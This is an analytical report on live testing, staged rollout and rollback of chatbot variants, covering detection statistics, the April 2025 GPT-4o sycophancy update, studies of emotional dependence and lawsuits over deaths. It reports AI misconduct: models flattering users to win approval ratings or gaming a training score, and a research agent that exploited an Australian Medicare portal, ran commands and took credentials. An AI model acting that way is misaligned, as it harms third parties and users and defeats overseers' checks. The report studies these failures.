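A harm budget could shorten the later steps. Suppose the company allows 50 serious cases for the release, and investigators have traced none to the variant by the end of the 1% step, after 2.1 million user-weeks of use. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 cases per 2.1 million user-weeks (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). At that rate, four weeks with 10 million users would cause about 57 cases, which is over the budget, so the company could stay at that step for only about three and a half weeks before it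 had to look at the evidence again.

Other changes would roll out on different schedules. A new button could go to half the users on its first day. A fix for dangerous answers might start at 10% of users and wait two days before expanding, because every week of delay leaves most people with the dangerous version.

### Judging risk before anyone knows it

The main objection to risk-based limits is that someone has to classify a change by risk before anyone knows what it does. Anthropic's instruction to Claude Code to keep its answers short would probably have gone into the lowest-risk group, yet it made the model worse. LinkedIn's replay started from the assumption that every experiment was low-risk, and the algorithm then flagged 29% of them, though it may have flagged some for large improvements.

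Supporters can reply that a change placed in the wrong risk category would still start small and face automatic checks. The checks help when they measure the harm the change causes. If a change to answer length made the chatbot colder towards people in distress, a company tracking only speed and complaints about length might miss the problem and expand the change to everyone.

Small changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together, as OpenAI suspected of the ones in its flattering model of April 2025. Parallel testing makes this easy to miss. Zhao and colleagues give each new feature its own rollout, so that engineers can trace a fault to its cause, and let many rollouts run at once. Suppose a chatbot's maker tests ten variants, each on a random 10% of its 100 million users. About a million people will have any particular pair of variants, but the chance that even one person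 has all ten is about 1 in 100. If all ten pass and the company launches them together, it will almost certainly be releasing a combination that nobody has used.

The best reply is to treat the combination as a variant of its own, which goes through the same steps as any other. Reviewers only have to check the combination that the company plans to launch, not all 1,024 possible combinations of ten changes. The FDA similarly asks manufacturers to assess the cumulative effect of their planned changes.

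Teams might also split a large change on purpose to avoid heavy review. If edits that lower the emotional-reliance score by less than one point are exempt, a team could make its chatbot much warmer through ten edits that each lower it by 0.9 points. The company can prevent this by measuring the total change since the last full review. If the limit on that total is two points, the third edit would trigger a new review. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly has developers set trigger points for re-evaluating a model.

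A running total works only for things that the company scores. Random audits can help with the rest. If reviewers fully examine a random 5% of the light changes, a team that makes one honest change has a 5% chance of an audit, while a team that splits its change into ten has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of at least one. Reviewers would also have to look at the team's other recent edits, since each piece may seem harmless by itself.

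Another remedy is to cap the number of tests running at once. If three variants each went to 10% of users, about 100,000 people would get all three, enough for a first look at their combined effects. But a cap of three would be far too low if it covered every experiment. LinkedIn ran 5,000 experiments a year, each lasting almost a month, so well over 300 were running at any time. The cap would therefore have to apply only to variants that could change how the model behaves towards people. Someone would still have to decide which variants those are, but that is easier than estimating how dangerous each one is.

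## Whether live tests detect harm in time

Quick testing and staged rollouts both rely on live tests to expose a harmful variant before many people have used it. In April 2025 OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on a small group of users. They liked it, so OpenAI released it to everyone. Three days later the company began withdrawing the new version because it flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

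### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

For this update, OpenAI added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also made changes involving fresher data and the model's memory of users. Each change looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially assessed that together they may have weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. OpenAI hadn't asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The company had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch checks. The only sign of a problem was a few testers' unease, so OpenAI relied on the good test results and launched the model.

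The thumbs ratings were part of both the model's training and its evaluation in the A/B test. If the model had learned to earn approval through flattery, it would do well on a test that measured approval.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. The company changed the system prompt late that night and started the full rollback on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

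Real use exposed a fault that the prepared tests had missed, as supporters of quick testing can fairly say, but only after the live test had favoured the model and it had launched. One likely reason the live test missed the fault is that people in a small test can't compare their experiences. After the launch, users posted examples of the model's absurd praise online. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential.

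OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In its fuller account of 2 May, it also promised to explicitly approve each new model's behaviour, improve its A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These promises were in addition to the sycophancy tests and the volunteer testing phase.

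### What employees told the New York Times

Seven months later, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gave a less flattering account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said users in the A/B test had preferred the new version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had warned that HH felt off. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

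The employees' account conflicts with OpenAI's statement that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. If the employees are right, people inside the company identified the fault before the launch but couldn't stop the launch. That would support giving reviewers the power to block a launch more than it would support improving the A/B test.

OpenAI has said that it looks at patterns of use in A/B tests, and its spokesperson told the reporters that it tracks whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Unnamed employees said that users returning daily helped HH win, and that Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 and linked to a memo with a target of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A variant that made some users dependent would help OpenAI meet that target, though the target doesn't prove that OpenAI weakened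 its safety checks.

OpenAI went back from HH to an earlier version, GG, which was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Sam Altman wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. An A/B test shows only how two versions differ, so comparing HH with GG couldn't have revealed that both flattered users. HH's flattery was so blatant that users exposed it within two days. GG had been in use since late March, and in March OpenAI's leaders had been getting strange emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. The company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

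### Three ways to miss harm

The April test failed because OpenAI measured what users liked and had no measure of sycophancy. A test can also fail because it produces too few cases of harm, or because it ends before the harm appears. These failures need different remedies:

| What goes wrong | More users | More time | Better guardrail metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few cases | Fixes it, if the company has enough users | Helps if cases keep occurring | Help by leaving out unrelated cases |
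| Harm appears after the test | No help | Fixes it | Help only if an early sign predicts the harm |
| Harm improves the metrics | Makes the wrong result look more certain | Helps if the variant's appeal wears off | Fix it, if they measure the right harm |

### How many users a test needs

Suppose that a harm happens to a proportion p₁ of users with the current version and p₂ with the variant. If the harm is rare and the two groups are equal in size, a test needs about this many people in each:

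users per group ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². An observed difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for the test to reach the usual target of an 80% chance of detecting it.

If a variant doubles a harm that normally affects 1 user in 10,000, the company needs about 235,000 users per group to detect the increase. The planned test of the warmer chatbot has a million users per group, which is enough. If the harm normally affects 1 user in 100,000, the company needs about 2.35 million per group, and the planned test has only about a 45% chance of detecting the doubling.

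The number of extra people harmed during the test is the size of the variant's group times the added risk:

extra cases ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)

When the variant doubles the harm, p₂ is twice p₁, and the answer is 7.84 × 3, or about 24, however rare the harm is. If the harm is rarer, the company just needs more users to produce those 24 cases. A smaller test harms fewer people but is more likely to miss the problem.

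Smaller increases in harm take more extra cases to detect. A tenfold increase takes only about ten extra cases, while a 10% increase takes about 165. If the starting rate is 1 in 100,000, detecting the 10% increase also takes 165 million people per group, which is more users than the chatbot has.

The company can improve on these figures without exposing more people. It could compare its million test users with all 99 million others, who are using the current version anyway. That would raise the chance of detecting the doubling from about 45% to between 70% and 80%. It could also look only for increases in harm and accept more false alarms, stopping one harmless variant in ten. Detecting a doubling with equal groups would then take about 14 extra cases instead of 24.

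A narrower measurement can help even more. The staged rollout of the warmer chatbot would probably miss a variant that raised the number of users showing signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week from 150 to 151 per 100,000, because detecting that increase takes about 236 million users per group. If the company counted only conversations in which the chatbot encouraged suicide, and these normally affect 1 user in 100,000, detecting one more case per 100,000 would take about 2.4 million users per group.

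Some harms may not appear in a test at all. Under the statistical "rule of three", if n users have no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing none. If a million users have no cases in a week, the true rate could still be about 3 per million, or 300 cases a week after a launch to 100 million people. To rule out a rate of even one case a week after the launch with the same confidence, the company would need 300 million user-weeks without a case.

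The rule also assumes the company would notice every case. If it notices only one in ten, the upper limit after a clean test rises from 300 cases a week to 3,000.

Many worrying conversations are more common than this. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, Claude risked severely distorting the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. In 0.048%, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. By the formula above, a test could detect a doubling of the 0.076% rate with about 31,000 conversations per group, if each came from a different person. A company with a million test users has plenty of data on harms like this if it looks for them.

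### Checking results before the test ends

Teams want to stop a plainly harmful test early, but the sample-size formula assumes that they look at the results only once, at the end. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) shows that if a team watches the results continuously and stops as soon as they look significant, false alarms are more than twice as common as they should be with 10,000 observations. If the test could run forever, a false alarm would be certain. In one real test, both groups had the same version, yet at one point the dashboard showed more than a 95% chance that one was better.

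Their solution is an "always valid" p-value. An ordinary p-value is the chance of getting results at least as extreme as those observed if the two versions are really the same. An always valid one satisfies a stricter condition:

P(p ≤ s at the moment of stopping) ≤ s

This has to hold for every threshold s and every rule for when to stop the test. With a 5% threshold, at most 5% of harmless variants will ever set off an alarm, even if someone checks the results every minute.

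Uber's rollout test meets this condition. Its threshold is reached when a range of possible differences fits the data 20 times better than no difference. If there is no real difference, the ratio of the two fits behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long they play, so the test has at most a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm.

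Suppose the warmer chatbot raises the rate of a harm from 1 to 10 per 100,000 users per week. Among a million users, it would cause 90 extra cases over the planned week. By the formula, the test needs a week of data from about 106,000 users per group. A million users would provide that much data in about 18 hours if the harm occurs at a steady rate. Even if the sequential test needed three times as much data, the company could stop on the third day, after about 30 extra cases.

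Three times is roughly the worst that Johari and colleagues report from more than 40,000 experiments on a commercial testing platform. The sequential test sometimes needed two or three times as many users as a fixed test whose designers had guessed the size of the effect exactly. When their guess was off by 30% or 50%, which is common in practice, the sequential test was typically much shorter. (All three researchers worked for or advised Optimizely, which sells testing software.)

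Software engineers already use live tests to block faulty releases. In a canary test, a random group of users gets the new release while the company counts problems such as errors and failed logins. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) provides a sequential test for such counts. A chatbot company could similarly count conversations that show signs of distress.

Monitoring more kinds of harm requires stronger evidence for each. Johari and colleagues show that a standard correction, which divides the error threshold by the number of metrics, still works with always valid p-values. With 20 guardrail metrics, the data must fit a difference 400 times better than no difference before the test triggers an alarm. In a test of fixed length, the same correction nearly doubles the number of users needed.

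Early stopping is most useful for ending a bad test. If the company also stops a test as soon as a variant looks better, slow harms have even less time to appear.

### Harm that takes weeks to appear

Two randomised studies have followed users of different chatbot variants for long enough to show why a one-week test can mislead. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking.

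In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, participants became sadder about their conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

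About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. About one more person in every 23 showed this pattern with a warm version than with a cold one. The difference was one in 11 between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version and people who discussed politics with a cold one.

The pattern comes from questionnaire ratings and isn't a diagnosis. The evidence that warmth made it more common is fairly weak (p = 0.025 on a one-sided test). A company would also usually compare a warmer version with a normal one, so the difference would probably be smaller. However, moderately warm versions produced more attachment than very warm ones, which seem to have put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was already slightly warm, so making it a little warmer would bring it closer to the level that produced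 the most attachment.

A test with only about 1,500 people per group could detect a difference of 1 in 23, but they would have to use the chatbot for four weeks. After four weeks of conversations, people who had used warm versions wanted AI companionship 5.8 points more than those who had used cold ones. In a separate part of the research, people had just one conversation, and the version's warmth made no detectable difference to how much they wanted AI companionship a month later.

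The other study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. People who used the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful and felt better after them than people who used the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They also became almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

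The drop in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had labelled that measure exploratory before the study began. They had also chosen conversation topics where agreeing with the user could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Still, all the versions used the same GPT-4o model with different instructions and processing, so a company could apparently produce the effect without retraining a model. Participants' social networks, agreeableness and prior trust in AI advice made no detectable difference to the main results, so screening out people with few friends might not prevent the effect.

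Neither study found that the warm or sycophantic versions made people's mental health worse on average. Kirk and colleagues also found no mental health benefit, despite the short-lived boost to mood. But their participants talked to the chatbot for only a few minutes a day, and the results could be different for someone who talks to it for hours.

To show whether a model causes harm, a live test needs a control group as well as enough time. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports on a month-long study that OpenAI ran with MIT in 2024. By the end, participants were less lonely, but they socialised less and were more dependent on the chatbot. Every participant used a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could have caused the changes in loneliness and socialising.

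A company can avoid this problem without delaying every launch by a month if it keeps a random group of users on the old version after the launch. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowering users became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't tell whether new models, a different mix of users or growing trust in AI explained the increase. A comparison group that stayed on an old version could have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

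Harm that develops slowly is harder to detect when versions change quickly. At one update every five hours, a Cursor user could use 134 versions in four weeks. If dependence takes a month to develop, no version lasts long enough to be tested for it. The company could still compare people who receive every update with people who stay on a fixed version, but this would show only whether the updates together had done harm.

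### When harm makes the numbers look better

A harm is hardest to notice when it improves the metrics the company uses to measure success. If a variant raises daily use by making people dependent, testing it on ten times as many users will only make the company more confident in it.

There is good evidence that harm can improve ratings too. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting people's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. Most users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept believing them and expressed no regret. Counting complaints would miss these users because they had no reason to complain.

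People also choose sycophantic chatbots when they can compare them with the alternatives. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without being told which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful.

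Longer tests can help, because a warm chatbot's appeal partly wears off. But in the study by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions still had higher engagement after 20 sessions, so a company that measured only engagement would have preferred them.

The better remedy is to measure the harm itself. OpenAI did this for sycophancy when it tested GPT-5 on real users in 2025. But the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says emotional dependency is difficult to measure, partly because it appears to be uncommon. Rarity seems a weak excuse for a company of OpenAI's size. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company later estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. A test could detect a doubling of that rate with about 16,000 users per group. Even if the software that labels conversations wrongly flagged 1% of users without these signs, about 87,000 per group would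 be enough.

Deciding what counts as unhealthy attachment, and recognising it in a conversation, takes expert judgement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts helped with an update on 3 October that cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%.

A new guardrail metric covers only the harm it was designed for. Internal tests of the warmer GPT-5 released in August 2025, for instance, found no rise in sycophancy, but they couldn't show whether people were becoming more attached to the chatbot.

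Companies can also spoil a good metric by training on it. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler warned that a model told not to be sycophantic might learn to avoid only obvious sycophancy. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If it then used the same scoring method to check the model in A/B tests, some of the reported improvement could come from the model learning what earns a good score. The thumbs ratings caused a similar problem in April. A safer approach is to keep some measurements out of training and have people read a sample of conversations from each group without knowing which version produced them.

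No metric based on users' conversations or ratings directly measures harm to third parties. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues classified as risking a distorted view of reality, the distortion most often concerned what someone else was thinking or feeling. Some users confronted people they believed were conspiring against them, and others ended relationships. An A/B test might count such a user as a satisfied customer who returned the next day, and the company would have no data on the other person.

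## Whether the harm from a bad variant can be undone

Rolling back a harmful variant protects people who haven't used it yet, but it doesn't undo the harm to those who have. They may already have acted on its advice, and any emails it sent are still in other people's inboxes. Supporters of quick testing rely on rollback to contain the damage, so their case is strongest for harms that can be repaired afterwards.

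| Effect | What people can repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Poor answers | The company can correct them and pay for losses | Anything serious the user did because of them |
| Lost work | The user can redo it | The lost time |
| Deleted data | The owner can restore a backup | Anything missing from the backup |
| Leaked data | The owner can change passwords and keys | Copies that other people have |
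| An agent's actions in other people's systems | The owner can close the hole and remove stray files | Whatever the agent read or sent, and changes nobody noticed |
| Emotional dependence | The user may recover with time and help | Distress, and friendships neglected in the meantime |
| Injury and death | Doctors can treat some injuries | Lasting injuries and every death |

Most of these harms have a documented or alleged case, but few of the cases trace back to a known variant.

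### Poor answers and lost work

*Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* recounts that a British Columbia court held Air Canada liable for misinformation from its chatbot. The airline could remedy that harm by paying compensation. As far as anyone has shown, the fault lay in the product as a whole, not in an experiment.

The same kind of fault can do lasting damage if the user acts on it. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a lawsuit by a man who alleges that ChatGPT gave him wrong medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says he put off getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. A reviewer can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether the harm will be reversible, because that depends on what the user does next.

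Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort for five weeks, a rare case in which a variant was clearly responsible for lost work. The company could quickly restore the setting, but any programmer whose code the change had made worse still had to find and fix the faults.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model on research questions. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

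The agent found that, without an account or password, it could make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It ran commands, copied internal files and wrote a small test file. This happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States).

The breach came from an unreleased model that OpenAI had connected to the internet, not from a live experiment. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places it "during internal training and evaluation". IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) adds that OpenAI never intended to release the model, which was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in public products. Nobody misused the model, since the task was an ordinary research question.

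A rule requiring review before any user is exposed to a variant would have allowed this breach, because no user was exposed to the model and everyone affected was a third party. The earlier formula for extra harm would have put the risk at zero, because it multiplies by the number of users exposed. AI agents must be reviewed before they can reach other people's systems, which may be months before the first customer tries them.

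OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of old training runs that the company started after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. So for nearly eight weeks nobody seems to have known there was anything to repair, and only OpenAI knew for the next four weeks.

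Even then the first accounts were unreliable. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. In a public statement 18 days later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The owner of a leaked password can easily change it, but only if they know it has leaked.

The government's early reassurance had a similar problem. OpenAI's models had also visited three other Australian sites, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling those visits "entirely normal". Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, describes less innocent visits. A model used credentials embedded in a public map to retrieve system settings and logs from a crime statistics bureau in New South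 Wales, and agents used an exposed key to download survey totals from Victoria's health department.

OpenAI found no sign that its model had opened patient records or deleted anything, and Marles called the effect of the Medicare breach "relatively minor". The victims still had to do most of the repair work. Services Australia's staff had to confirm the weakness, investigate it and secure the system, and a minister asked for the old portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. OpenAI replaced live internet access in these research environments with stored copies of web pages. It also paused training with tools for its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the company is checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches.

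### The lawsuits over deaths

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), calls this the first wrongful-death suit against the company. The suit alleges that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

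OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company argues in its court filing that Adam broke the terms of service, which forbid asking for advice about suicide, and that he had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began at 11. The chat logs in the filing are sealed, so outsiders can't check how either side selected from them.

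Seven more suits followed in November 2025. Four concerned suicides, and according to Fortune (2025) the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. In the other three, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions. In February 2026 a California judge grouped 12 suits (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). In their petition, the plaintiffs object to the product's design, including its memory for intimate details, its human-like mannerisms and its tendency to affirm users' emotions.

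OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o, so it was a long series of variants, although the petition describes the cases as involving the "same AI product (and even version)". According to reports, the plaintiffs mostly blame GPT-4o's design over many months, and none blames an A/B test.

OpenAI's update of 24 April 2025 could not have caused Adam Raine's death, because he had died 13 days earlier. When OpenAI rolled the update back, it restored a version that had been in use since late March, presumably the one Raine had used in his last weeks. If his family's allegations are right, the rollback restored a dangerous model.

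The nearest thing to evidence about a specific change comes from Orlins, in *Objection*, a campaigning newsletter that draws on the complaint. In February 2025 OpenAI revised its rules for ChatGPT's behaviour and no longer listed self-harm as forbidden content. Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to a few hundred in April, and the proportion about self-harm rose tenfold. This fits the family's account, but depression that was getting worse for other reasons could also explain it, and one person's history can't separate the two. By OpenAI's estimate, more than a million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and some of them would die whatever the chatbot wrote. Only a comparison between groups could show how many more died because of a particular version.

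Two later cases make it harder either to blame GPT-4o alone or to clear it. One is that of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado who died in November 2025. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* says he was using what the complaint calls ChatGPT 4. His mother's suit is one of the 12 that Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes as arising from GPT-4o. If he did use GPT-4o, he was using a model that OpenAI had withdrawn in August and brought back after users protested.

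Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, more than two months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that his parents allege ChatGPT led him from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism. They say he asked it directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that it alerted nobody. If so, retiring GPT-4o did not remove the danger from ChatGPT.

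Some of the alleged victims never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both estates have sued, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including the belief that his mother was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge let the suit over Soelberg's death continue alongside the suit over his mother's death, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge ruled that the two cases differ enough to proceed separately, but didn't decide whether ChatGPT caused either death.

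Other suits describe deliberate misuse. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports James Gates's allegation that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, though prosecutors dropped their case against her for lack of evidence. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University alleges that the chatbot failed to recognise the gunman as a threat. If these claims are true, a person chose to do harm and the product failed to hinder them. OpenAI says that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT too, so the courts must also decide whether to attribute a death to misuse or to a faulty product.

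*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight new complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026. If the families win, they can get money and perhaps a safer product for other people.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why irreversible choices call for extra caution. If a developer dams a valley today, nobody can preserve it next year after learning how much it was worth. Leaving the valley alone for now keeps both choices open. Economists call the value of that flexibility option value, and it exists even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Someone who only compares the average results of building and not building today will build too often.

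For example, suppose the warmer variant of a chatbot has a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being bad. If it is good, it is worth 10 points in each of two periods. If it is bad, showing it to everyone does 150 points of damage in total, and a rollback can't undo any of it. A safety review or a trial takes up the first period.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 | 3 |
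| Perfect review, then launch if good | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Review that misses half of bad variants | 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 150 | 1.5 |
| Trial on 1% of users that reveals the truth | 0.9 × 10.1 − 0.1 × 1.5 | 8.94 |
| Trial on 1% that reveals nothing, then launch | 0.9 × 10.1 − 0.1 × 150 | −5.91 |

(The 10.1 is 0.1 points from the trial plus 10 from the launch.)

Launching now has a positive expected value, but a perfect review before launch triples it. The review forgoes 9 points of expected benefit in the first period but avoids 15 points of expected damage. The 1% trial does almost as well as the review, because exposing so few people to a variant that may be bad lowers the expected value by only 0.06 points.

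Whether the company detects the harm matters far more. If a method misses a proportion m of bad variants, the review is worth 9 − 15m and the trial 8.94 − 14.85m. At the same miss rate, the two differ by less than a tenth of a point, so the company should choose the method more likely to detect the harm.

Whether a review or a live experiment is more likely to catch a fault depends on the fault. Reviewers with a good set of prepared conversations can catch a chatbot that praises every idea, while an A/B test that counts thumbs-up ratings may favour it. Real use is more likely than a review to expose a coding model that fails only on large, messy projects. Neither a short review nor a one-week trial is likely to catch users' growing dependence on a model.

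Using both a review and a trial helps if they miss different bad variants. Suppose the review takes only the first few days of the period, the trial fills the rest, and each independently misses half of the bad variants. Either one alone is worth about 1.5 points. Together they miss a quarter of the bad variants and are worth about 5.3 points.

The last row of the table also describes a common mistake, which is to launch a variant because a trial found no problem, when the trial may have been unable to detect one. A company that does this loses 5.91 points on average, whereas it would lose 0.06 if it dropped the variant after the same trial.

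If a rollback could contain the harm, launching now would become the better choice. Suppose a bad variant did 15 points of damage before the company noticed and withdrew it. Launching now would then be worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 15, or 16.5 points, while even a perfect review would still be worth only 9. This is why it makes sense to ship a new button the same day but hold back a new personality, whose harm may be harder to undo.

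The example also overstates the value of small trials by assuming that damage is proportional to exposure. A single agent with internet access might do all its damage during the trial. In that case the trial would be worth −5.91 points even if it revealed whether the variant was bad, because the result would come too late to prevent the damage.

Supporters of quick testing reasonably reply that the harm from delay can't be undone either. A person in crisis this week gets whichever model is running, and a better one next month will come too late to help them through it. In the example, a perfect review beats an immediate launch only if a good variant is worth less than about 16.7 points per period (15 ÷ 0.9). A fix for dangerous answers could easily be worth more than that, especially if the current version is harming people every day.

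They can also point out that Arrow, Fisher and Henry assume people learn something while they wait. If nobody can learn how a variant behaves without using it, waiting wastes a period. Launching a period late with no new knowledge is worth −6 points. This is a strong argument for a small trial, provided the trial measures the right thing and small exposure means small damage. It doesn't justify skipping a review that could have found the fault without exposing anyone.

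### When withdrawing a model does harm

A rollback can also hurt people, because it changes a product they are using. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default and removed the older model for most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that thousands protested within hours. One student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days.

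OpenAI made its final withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that the model had by then been in ChatGPT for 641 days, 451 of them as the default. Outside developers lost access to the most recent version on 17 February. The newest fixed copy that OpenAI still offered them dated from November 2024, so people who wanted the later model could not get it back.

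Lai studied 1,482 English posts from nine days of the August protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person who used the model as a creative partner called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Users in Japan reacted similarly. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes one who compared the old model to a friend and cried all morning.

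These posts are evidence of distress among people who cared enough to post, but they can't show how common it was. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. Wu collected 61,846 posts, but all carried the protesters' hashtag. People also write for effect on social media, and neither study measured anyone's health.

The attachment seems to have come from the product over a long period, since GPT-4o was updated many times while people were growing fond of it. It is also unclear how much of the attachment was harmful. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. On that view, protests are a poor guide to whether a model is good for its users. But some protesters were only objecting to the loss of a tool they worked with, which isn't unhealthy.

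Lai found that posts describing a forced loss of choice were more likely to frame the protest as a matter of rights. The study can't show that one caused the other, but it suggests that a withdrawal would be easier to bear if users had notice and time to choose between the old and new models. But everyone who keeps the old model remains exposed to its risks. If the suit over Austin Gordon's death is right about the model and its effects, bringing GPT-4o back harmed him far more than its absence would have.

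The warmer chatbot raises the same problem on a smaller scale. After a one-week test, most people would probably lose the new personality without much distress. But the people whom Kirk and colleagues followed for four weeks grew sadder about parting from their chatbot, especially if it was warm. A company that runs a month-long test to see whether its variant makes people dependent may therefore make some of them dependent during the test.

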